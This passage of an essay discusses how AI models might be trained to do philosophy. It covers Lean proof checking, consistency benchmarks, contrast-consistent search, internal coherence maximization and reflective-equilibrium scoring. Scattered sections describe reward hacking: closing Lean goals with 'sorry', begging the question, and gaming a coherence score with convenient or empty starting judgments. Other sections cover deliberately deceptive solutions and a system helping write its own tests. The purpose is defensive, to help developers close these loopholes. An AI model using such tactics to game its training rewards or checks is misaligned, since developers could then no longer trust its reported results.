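The answers were consistent across sites but varied widely between stories. Most people denied that Emma knew even when there were no fakes, so something other than luck must explain much of why her story looks like a far better counterexample than Darrel's when only the lucky versions are compared. Luck lowered the share of people who attributed knowledge by 11 to 17 points in every story. A developer collecting verdicts should therefore ask about matched versions of each case, in more than one wording, and keep the cases where the verdict depends on the feature the counterexample is about. Darrel's story would probably be excluded, since most people credit him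 with knowledge even when he is lucky.

A model trained on the surviving cases would learn a widely shared concept of knowledge, which is less than learning what knowledge is. It would also learn little about difficult cases, because people disagree about those.

### Concepts without exact definitions

There may be no exact definition for the models to find. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. Bernard Suits replied in 1978 by defining game-playing as, roughly, the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Attempts to define "knowledge" favour Wittgenstein's side. Philosophers have revised the definition many times since Gettier, and according to Machery and colleagues, further counterexamples have undermined every revision.

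If most concepts are like this, a model can keep finding valid counterexamples, and revising the definition to handle them will never finish. Scoring definitions by the share of hidden cases they get right avoids this problem, since a short definition that handles 95% of cases can be valuable even if no definition handles them all. Drucker and Mahowald disagree about whether exact definitions exist, but both rely only on approximate ones.

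Counterexamples still refute claims that allow no exceptions. "It is always wrong to lie" is false if a single lie is permissible, whether or not anyone can define lying. Checking whether the example fits the concept is harder here, though, because a strict Kantian may deny that the lie is permissible.

### Putting an argument into a proof checker

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". A computer can check such a list without using the statements' meanings. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a richer language, but it also checks every step by fixed rules.

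Landon Elkind describes how to use such a program on a philosophical text. One formalizes the key notions, has the computer process the file, fixes the errors, and then works out what the result means for philosophy. The argument about Aunt Dahlia, which tries to derive an "ought" from two apparently descriptive premises, takes five lines in Lean:

```
theorem dahlia (Believes : Prop → Prop) (Ought : Prop)
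    (belief : Believes Ought)
    (truth : ∀ p, Believes p → p) :
    Ought :=
  truth Ought belief
```

The first line introduces Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and a statement called "Ought", which stands for "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline". The second line is the premise that she believes this statement, and the third is the premise that, for every statement p, if she believes p, then p is true. The fourth line is the conclusion, and the last is the proof, which applies the second premise to her belief about Bertie.

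Lean accepts this proof, but "Ought" is only a label, and the proof would still pass if the label stood for any other proposition. The check also doesn't show whether either premise already contains an "ought", which is what LMCA's raters had to decide.

The arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem can also both pass the check if each includes its own principle of rational choice as a premise. Formalizing the arguments in Lean is useful because it makes these principles explicit, but it can't determine which principle is correct.

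Validity alone is easy to exploit as a reward. A model can make any argument valid by including the conclusion among the premises, or by including two premises that contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic. In Lean, it can also write "sorry", a command that closes any goal without proving it, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains. Developers can ban "sorry" and unapproved axioms automatically, but deciding whether a premise begs the question takes judgment. Logos Labs' *The Technology* describes a proof checker, still in development, whose successful proofs would serve as positive signals for training AI. Training on these proofs could make a model's deductions more reliable, but the model would need another signal to learn which premises to believe.

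A valid argument with plausible premises may still give only weak support to its conclusion. If it has five premises and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is guaranteed only to be at least 50% likely.

### What the translation can hide

*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 university course, points out that a proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author meant. For example, an old joke concludes that a ham sandwich is better than eternal happiness, because nothing is better than eternal happiness and a ham sandwich is better than nothing. If a model translates "nothing" as the name of a thing and adds the premise that "better than" is transitive, Lean will accept the argument. The original argument fails because "nothing" means something different in each premise, and the translation removes that difference.

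In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI can change the meaning of a written proof to get a version that Lean accepts. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Mathematicians who mainly want to know whether a theorem is true can accept a different proof of it. In philosophy, people usually want to know whether a particular argument works, and proving its conclusion from other premises doesn't show whether it does.

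One safeguard is to have a second model translate the formal version back into English without seeing the original, and then ask the original's author whether the translation matches. The second model should not share in the reward for a successful proof, since that would reward it for hiding differences.

### Pensatura

Pensatura, an AI system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing, combines a proof checker with other ways of assessing arguments. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) says a prototype already uses about two billion tokens a day. The system assigns AI models to investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and keeps their work so that later inquiries can build on it. For now, it covers philosophical questions about AI research.

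Each argument in Pensatura's records has a list of premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can defend or attack that claim. If the claim is that the conclusion follows with certainty, and someone has formalized the argument, Lean can check the claim. The prototype also has "machinery for probabilistic assessment", which matters because most philosophical arguments aim only to make their conclusions more plausible.

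Clay gives the example of an AI laboratory deciding how much a research system may do on its own, when the system helped write the tests used to judge it. Suppose someone argues that the system passed, and that any system that passes can safely run experiments unsupervised. Lean would confirm that these premises imply that this system can safely do so. But the second premise is doubtful, since a system that helps write its own test may have made the test too easy. Deciding how much a pass should count and how much risk the laboratory may take requires evidence and judgment.

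The records also include rival readings of a text and separate what an author argued from later improvements. This could help with translation. If one reading makes an argument valid and another makes its premises plausible, but no reading does both, the argument depends on an ambiguity, as the ham sandwich joke does.

Clay is still asking philosophers to help work out when a system like this would count as a success. Justin Weinberg, who introduced the post on Daily Nous, doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers. A developer who shares that doubt could still use formalized arguments to train a model, by rewarding it for valid arguments whose premises are acceptable to people who reject the conclusion. Those people would then have to give up a premise or accept the conclusion. They should rate the premises before they see the conclusion, because a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem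 may find a premise less obvious after learning that the argument supports one-boxing.

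## Consistency as a test and as a reward

Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion has made a mistake, and we can see this even if we don't know which claim is false. A developer could look for such mistakes across everything a model says about philosophy and reward the model for making fewer of them, without having to judge whether its conclusions are true.

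A set of beliefs is consistent if it contains no contradiction, either directly or in what the beliefs imply. It is coherent if some of the beliefs also give reasons to accept others. "Whales are mammals" and "Paris is in France" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other. "Whales are mammals" and "whales have lungs" support each other.

### Finding an error without the answer

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to claim A, that a perfect digital copy of a person would be conscious. Asked separately, it assigns 55% to A and B both being true, where B is the claim that deleting the copy would be wrong. A is true whenever A and B are both true, so P(A) must be at least as high as P(A and B), but the model's P(A) is 15 points lower. Whatever the right probabilities are, at least one of the model's answers is off by 7.5 points or more.

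The model can improve its answers without learning anything about consciousness. The table compares the total squared error of its two answers with the total if it moved both to 47.5%.

| What is actually true | 40% and 55% | 47.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.563 | 0.551 |
| A but not B | 0.663 | 0.501 |
| Not A | 0.463 | 0.451 |

The consistent answers are more accurate in every row. However, two of the three gains are tiny, and answers of 90% and 80% would be consistent even if no copy could be conscious.

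### Testing models for consistency

ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this idea to conceptual questions. For example, Cooper and colleagues ask one instance of a model for P(A) and another for P(A and B). Using separate instances stops the model from adjusting its second answer to fit its first. Every item asks for either probabilities or an order of preference. A model would fail a preference item if it preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

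Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these constraints, covering 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count toward the index. The checks matter because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for being right.

A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and random guessing would score 0. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach 100. GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18% of the items, so its score is based on partial data. A model that refuses to answer can't contradict itself, so anyone who turned such a test into a reward would have to penalize refusals.

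Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them. Consistency alone is not a good reason to trust that reasoning, as a simpler kind of test shows. According to *LogiConBench* (2026), inconsistencies can spread through a chain of reasoning and disrupt all of it. Leading models had passed 95% accuracy on older tests of logical consistency, so *LogiConBench* generates harder ones. A program builds a network of abstract propositions, works out every consistent way to label a selection of them true or false, and translates the propositions into ordinary language. Leading models still found these tests difficult when the benchmark appeared.

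There are eight ways to label the statements "if fish feel pain, angling is wrong", "fish feel pain" and "angling isn't wrong" as true or false. On the simplest reading of "if", four of these are consistent. A model that chooses any of those four passes a consistency test, but only one of them is correct.

### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers have tried to get correct answers out of a model using little more than consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's internal activity as it reads each. A small program called a probe then converts that activity into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is true and p⁻ that "No" is true. Training adjusts the probe, but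 not the model, to reduce the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
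| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method can sort claims into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the more accurate labelling, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to choose that, in principle, doesn't need one.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model didn't fall.

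These results don't show that consistency led the probe to the truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, whatever the correct answers are.

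They then showed that this can happen in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance. When the text instead mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the film, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. CCS also made nearly the same predictions as a standard statistical method that finds the largest differences in the data and ignores consistency, so consistency may have contributed little even where CCS worked.

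In philosophy, "what a utilitarian would say" and "what most philosophers believe" are features of this kind. Either could achieve as low a loss as the truth does, and a model trained on a great deal of philosophy probably represents both.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) adds a form of mutual support. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a list of claims and search for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

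U = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when a pretrained model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much this counts. The algorithm begins by labelling a few claims at random, typically eight. It then picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, the algorithm relabels the pair in the consistent way that scores best. It keeps the change if U rises. It also occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a bad start, but does so less often as the search goes on. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

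For example, the list might contain "lying is more harmless than honesty", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and the reverse of each. There are four ways to label these claims without contradiction. The model's existing understanding of "harmless" favours the one that rates honesty and correct code as more harmless.

The table shows the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels and on labels from outside, with CCS for comparison.

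| Task | ICM's labels | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' choices) | 53.0% |

The researchers also used the method to build a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another reward model did the scoring, so these results measure approval more than correctness.

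Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can only elicit a concept that is already prominent in the model. If good philosophy differs from what the model's training texts treat as good philosophy, ICM cannot detect the difference.

Mutual predictability seems to matter more than the check for contradictions. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. One method, which repeatedly gives a model its own earlier answers as examples, produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

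Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applied ICM to everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On one dataset, ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time with all four models tested. On a second dataset, agreement for an 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions.

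Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian result to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people. A simpler explanation may be that the task is mostly guessing what the raters enjoy. Their sample question is whether an afternoon of hide and seek is more pleasant if a little brother giggles or if he gets tired enough to nap. In both datasets "accuracy" means agreement with crowd workers, and the second dataset excludes ambiguous cases. The study therefore shows that a model can reconstruct conventional moral opinion from its own judgments about which answers are consistent with each other.

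### Coherence as an objective

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability under a pretrained model, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In the paper's example, a model assigns a probability of 30% to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and so is ketchup on fries, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent combination.

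A similar preference in ethics could favour a theory such as utilitarianism, whose verdicts are easy to predict from one another, over a mixture of verdicts that are each more plausible on their own. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether moral truths are also easy to predict from one another.

In one experiment, 40 rounds of coherence optimization raised a small model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. The text sometimes became unnatural after many rounds, which Qiu and colleagues suggest may be overoptimization. They recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to fall, but in philosophy a developer could monitor only readability, because there is no answer key for measuring accuracy.

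Another of their experiments is more encouraging. A very small model judged GPT-5's solutions to advanced maths problems, some of which GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing. The judge rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it assessed them one at a time. But when the researchers measured how well solutions to about five related problems fitted together, the honest ones scored higher. Checking a persuasive argument against what its author says about related questions could expose similar inconsistencies. However, a philosopher who sincerely holds a mistaken theory may apply it consistently to every case, so this check could miss the error.

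### When the answers are unknown

Researchers could evaluate all these methods only because they had answers or human labels to compare with. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests that more closely resemble real uses. They tried several methods, including CCS and the substitute for ICM that takes less compute, and none was reliable.

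A sentence in which a character agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. When the researchers asked for the factual correctness of statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Consistency doesn't prevent this, because verdicts based on political leaning can be perfectly consistent.

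They also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, hoping that the methods would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident about both. Treating confidence about a political claim as an error takes a side on whether such claims have answers, and the mixture was artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. The result still matters for philosophy, because a developer without an answer key could miss the failure if the methods' confidence gave little warning that they had reached a question they couldn't settle.

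### Consistently wrong

Conspiracy theories and mistaken moral theories can be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that coherence optimization starts from a pretrained model, whose training texts already make most coherent falsehoods improbable. They add that wrong ideologies almost always come to conflict with something new, as the defence of slavery did with the idea of universal human rights.

This answers the objection about conspiracy theories better than the one about ethics. A slaveholder could remove the contradiction by denying that rights are universal, and some defenders of slavery did. To be consistent, they had to give up one of their beliefs, but consistency didn't determine which one. A model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society might also have assigned the defence of slavery a fairly high probability from the start.

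A model can also become consistent by never committing to an answer. If it treats unrelated claims as coin tosses, giving 50% to A, 50% to B and 25% to both, its probabilities will always be coherent but never useful. Or it can become dogmatic, adopting one theory with complete certainty and deriving every verdict from it. CCS penalises indecision, but its loss is a hundred times lower at 99% confidence than at 90%, whatever the evidence. Without its check for contradictions, ICM sometimes gave every claim the same label, and on the task about helpful replies it almost always did.

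Contradictions show anyone checking a model's work where to look for mistakes. If a developer rewards a model for avoiding contradictions, the model may learn to defend the same mistakes more smoothly. Consistency is therefore safer as a test than as the main reward. If it is part of the reward, the developer could add questions with known answers, on which a model that answers by coin toss would do badly. The developer could also check for dogmatism by showing the model strong new arguments and seeing whether its probabilities change.

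### Whether moral truths form a system

The case for rewarding coherence assumes that truths fit together. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, traces some of the optimism about AI to this assumption, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: "all the true things are connected in the world". If that is right, a model can fill gaps in its training data by inference. Suppose a three-by-three grid contains a single cross. If you know that the cross isn't in the top or bottom row, or in the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could also correct errors, as a detective exposes colluding witnesses when their story conflicts with an established fact.

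Queloz argues that consistency may not help a model improve in normative domains, which concern values and how things ought to be. Value pluralists hold that there are many basic values, which can conflict. If the truths about these values don't form a coherent whole, a model can't infer the missing ones from those it has, which makes it harder for the model to improve.

Even a test of consistency could depend on a disputed philosophical principle. Suppose you have promised to help two friends in different cities at the same hour. You ought to help the first, and you ought to help the second. If two duties always combine into one, you ought to help both. But you can't, and if "ought" implies "can", it is false that you ought to help both. Bernard Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to pluralism, responded in the 1960s by denying that duties always combine. A benchmark that included the combining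 rule among its constraints would penalize his position as inconsistent for rejecting a principle that is itself in dispute.

The best reply is that values can conflict without any moral claims contradicting each other. If you make two promises and can't keep both, it can still be true that you have a reason to keep each one. The rule P(A) ≥ P(A and B) applies to moral claims too, so a test like ACCoRD still makes sense in ethics if its makers avoid disputed principles. Moral judgments can also still lend each other some support, since two cases that are alike in every relevant respect should get the same verdict.

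But this reply defends consistency better than it defends coherence. Knowing that a promise outweighs a kindness in one case may tell you little about the next, and a reward for predictable verdicts would then push a model toward a tidier morality than the true one. Everyday moral judgments are evidently orderly enough for ICM to recover many of them, but pluralists are mainly concerned with harder cases. Queloz concludes that people must play a greater part in such decisions and that we can rely less on models to deliberate for us. Queloz's later article, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, discusses Muriel Leuenberger's argument that the personal nature of these decisions also counts against personalised AI advisers.

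A developer could measure how orderly a person's values are before rewarding coherence. The person would think carefully about a hundred moral dilemmas and give a verdict on each, and a model would see eighty of the verdicts and predict the rest. If the model predicted well on questions about fairness but poorly where loyalty conflicts with honesty, the developer would have some reason to reward coherence only on the first kind of question. Poor predictions might also mean that the person had judged carelessly, so the developer should ask them to judge the same dilemmas again a few weeks later.

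## Reflective equilibrium as a training objective

A consistency check can show that two moral beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. Many moral philosophers decide by seeking reflective equilibrium, the fit between principles and judgments that Carlsmith treats as a goal of philosophy. They also try to keep most of their original judgments and to find a few simple principles that explain a lot. If a developer could measure how well a set of beliefs meets these standards, they could use the measurement as a reward.

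### Adjusting principles and judgments

Nelson Goodman described the idea behind reflective equilibrium in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of logic. We trust a rule because it yields inferences we accept, and an inference because it follows our rules. When a rule and an inference clash, we amend whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started from judgments that people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer, and left out hesitant ones.

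Suppose Maya believes that one should always save the largest number of lives. She also believes that one should divert a trolley toward one person to save five, but shouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five. Her principle implies that she should push him.

Maya could give up the judgment. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that our reluctance to push is an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range, and that this has no moral importance. If she finds that convincing, she can keep the principle and accept pushing.

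She could instead amend the principle to "save the most lives unless this means using someone as a tool." The amended principle fits both of her judgments, but it also has to fit new ones. In a case devised by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track loops back toward the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if the one man's body stops it. Diverting it now uses him as a tool, yet many people still think it is permissible. If Maya agrees, she has to amend the principle again.

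In narrow reflective equilibrium, Maya would look only for principles that match her initial judgments, with minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories such as Singer's account of how our emotions evolved, and any of her beliefs could change. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider everything this requires. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* notes that some people use the term for a temporary fit among someone's current beliefs, and others for the stable state a person would reach after hearing every possible argument. A developer can only hope to score the temporary fit.

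### A formula for equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow method into a formal model. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences, their denials and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences they currently accept, and C₀ is the set they started with. Their theory, T, is a set of principles from the same list. The theory has to be consistent, but the commitments may have conflicting implications. The model scores the combination with an achievement function:

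Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

The three weights, α, add up to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 minus the square of a fraction.

| Measure | What it rewards | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Account, A | A theory that matches the commitments | 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, plus 0.3 for each implication that isn't a commitment, divided by the number of sentences |
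| Systematicity, S | A few principles that imply a lot | The number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies |
| Faithfulness, F | Keeping the initial commitments | The number of initial commitments dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences |

A sentence and its denial count as one sentence here, and a theory implies its own principles. Starting from C₀, the model picks the theory with the highest Z, then the commitments with the highest Z given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Because Z never falls and there are finitely many combinations, the process always ends.

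Maya's problem involves five sentences. Two are principles: "always save the largest number" and "never kill one person to save others". The other three are verdicts: divert the trolley, push the man, and send the only lifeboat to five drowning people rather than to one. The first principle implies all three verdicts. The second implies that Maya shouldn't divert or push, and implies nothing about the lifeboat. At first, she favours diverting the trolley and sending the lifeboat to the five, but opposes pushing the man. The table uses the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

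| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the largest number | Her initial three | 0.898 | 1 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Save the largest number | All that the theory implies, including pushing | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Save the largest number | The same, except that she still refuses to push | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Never kill | All that the theory implies, with no view on the lifeboat | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.984 |
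| Her three initial verdicts, used as principles | All that they imply, including that both general principles are false | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.912 |

The process adopts the first principle (0.964), reverses her judgment about pushing (0.996) and stops. The last row keeps every initial judgment and would pass a test of consistency alone, but it has the lowest score because it needs three principles to explain three verdicts.

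Maya thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. If this case replaces the lifeboat, the second principle, "never kill", fits two of her three judgments, so the process adopts it and reverses her judgment about diverting the trolley, again with a score of 0.996. The developer who chooses the cases may therefore be choosing the moral theory. If the list includes both the lifeboat and the surgeon, the two principles tie for the best possible score, 0.989, but the process always ends with "never kill". It first adopts "never kill" and adds her lifeboat verdict as a second principle (0.960), then drops the verdict because "never kill" alone scores higher.

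### Whether the process finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process on a topic with seven sentences, starting from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and it ended at the highest possible Z 95% of the time. It can miss the best state because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and reaching a better state may require changing both at once.

The highest Z doesn't guarantee a perfect fit either. In a "full equilibrium", the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Only 75% of the best states the process reached met this condition, so about 71% of all runs ended in a full equilibrium. With randomly varied weights, the figure was about 57%.

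Reflective equilibrium is harder to reach on larger topics. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model on topics with 12 to 18 sentences. According to the report's *Summary*, a fairly low share of the results were full equilibria. As topics grew, versions that could change only one sentence at a time became less likely to end at a best state. This is a concern for language models because they would probably also revise their beliefs a little at a time.

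The best state isn't always unique, as Maya's tie shows. Beisbart and colleagues found the same in one of their four main examples, where the initial commitments fitted two incompatible principles equally well. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, but they still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

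### Scoring a language model

*Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, a research plan posted on a forum, proposes to focus on the process of approaching equilibrium. Z could be used as one way to reward that process. A developer would record starting judgments about, say, 200 cases and ask a model for principles and revised judgments. A second model would receive only the principles and work out what they imply about each case. A program would then calculate Z, and training would reinforce the attempts with the highest scores.

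A language model could avoid the formal model's main practical limit by proposing a few promising revisions instead of searching through every possible set of commitments. A reconstruction of Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, which gives about 850 billion possible sets to compare at each step.

However, the reward would be easy to exploit if the model supplied its own starting judgments. If Maya had favoured pushing from the start, she would have scored 1, because her judgments would already have fitted the principle. She would also have scored 1 if she had started with no judgments, because she would have had none to change. Training on Z would therefore teach a model to start with whatever judgments are easiest to systematize, or to claim that it has none. Faithfulness doesn't prevent this, because it only measures changes made after the start. The developer should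 take the starting judgments from people, or from a copy of the model saved before training, and keep those judgments fixed throughout training.

Another loophole is to pack everything into one principle. "Divert trolleys, send lifeboats to the larger group and never push people off bridges" fits all of Maya's initial judgments, and the formula gives any theory with a single principle the maximum score for systematicity. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list of sentences, but a language model writes its own principles instead of choosing them from a list. Counting words instead of principles would help. Testing the principles on new cases that people have judged and the model hasn't seen would help more, because a principle that only lists old verdicts has no implications for new cases.

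Vague principles cause the opposite problem. "Treat everyone with respect" could seem to imply almost any verdict, depending on who applies it. The developer could have several copies of the second model work out the implications separately, and withhold credit for any verdict on which they disagree.

### Models that revise their own answers

Qiu and colleagues present coherence optimization as a practical relative of reflective equilibrium. Their model answers a set of questions, then repeatedly replaces some of its answers with new ones it generates after reading others. The model never has to state a principle, so the procedure is closer to a version of reflective equilibrium that only requires judgments at all levels of generality to agree with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the index of one of Rawls's later books for this version.

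When each new answer depended only on the latest answers, results varied widely between runs, and the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of responses. Qiu and colleagues made the process more stable by drawing half of the new answers from the original model. This works somewhat like faithfulness, because it stops the model from drifting too far from where it began. Accuracy on maths questions outside the process rose from about 30% to 40%.

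The starting point was useful even though only about a quarter of the initial answers to the main questions were correct. That is encouraging for a method that relies on imperfect starting judgments, but the result may depend on the subject. Wrong answers to maths problems tend to be wrong in different ways, while correct answers follow from the same rules of arithmetic, so revising for coherence can favour the correct ones. Moral mistakes, however, may support one another, as the beliefs of a slaveholding society did.

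Some philosophers might question whether a model that does this is revising beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that norms for changing beliefs over time, such as updating on evidence by Bayes' rule, don't yet apply to many language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive anything. The argument has less force against reflective equilibrium, because Maya changed her mind by comparing beliefs she already had, and a model can at least compare sentences it has already produced. In practice, revisions made within one conversation usually disappear when it ends, so a developer who wants them to last has to train the model on the results.

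### Bad starting judgments

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the moral beliefs people are initially confident in are credible. If they aren't, making them coherent may only produce coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone whose considered judgment is that killing people at random is morally required. If that person judges three such killings to be required and adopts the principle that random killing is required, they score a perfect 1 on Z, while Maya scores 0.996.

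Defenders reply that the critics underestimate how much wide reflection can change a person's views. Maya could learn that her reluctance to push has an evolutionary explanation, or that the order in which she read the cases affected her verdicts, and correct for either. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies the method to training language models, also argues that the wide version deals better with unreliable intuitions. Defenders add that removing bad judgments in advance would require moral standards that the method is supposed to help us find. They concede that someone who starts with a sufficiently perverse view may keep it, but compare that person to a committed creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions.

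The comparison with science also helps the critics, because an experiment can count against the creationist's view, while the advocate of random killing may never face an argument that they have to accept. A reward should therefore use Z only to compare revisions that begin from the same judgments. A developer can use it to check whether one revision of Maya's views is better organised than another, but a higher score for a different starting point doesn't make that starting point more credible. Good starting judgments have to come from another source, such as people who have had time to deliberate.

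### Several equilibria and a choice of weights

Critics also object that two people, or one person on two occasions, can reach conflicting equilibria. T. M. Scanlon replies that reaching an equilibrium doesn't automatically justify accepting the result. When two people disagree, they should trace where their views diverged and ask who made the better decision at that point. If neither did, their views may be equally well justified, which Scanlon regards as a kind of pluralism, not relativism.

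When several equilibria earn the same reward, chance events early in training might determine which one a model settles on and then defends confidently. Running the process many times from the same starting judgments would expose this. If 95 of 100 runs ended with the same verdict on organ theft, that verdict wouldn't depend much on the path taken, although it could still be false. If the runs split evenly, the developer could train the model to present both positions and name the judgment that each requires giving up.

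Developers face a similar choice when they set the weights. If the weights on account and faithfulness are swapped, Maya's best option is to keep the principle and still refuse to push. These commitments contradict each other, so she doesn't reach an equilibrium. Brandt also complained that the method is too conservative, but Beisbart and colleagues point out that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They consider choosing weights that produce the results the method's defenders expect, varying the weights by topic, or letting the person reflecting choose them. A developer who sets α_F to 0.10 is therefore taking a position on how much intuitions should count relative to theories, even if the weight looks like a technical setting.

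A developer can at least find out which conclusions depend on that position. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several settings of the weights have the same best states, every weighted average of those settings has them too. A developer could therefore test the extremes of a reasonable range and reward only the conclusions that hold at every extreme. For a large topic, though, finding the best states is the difficult part.

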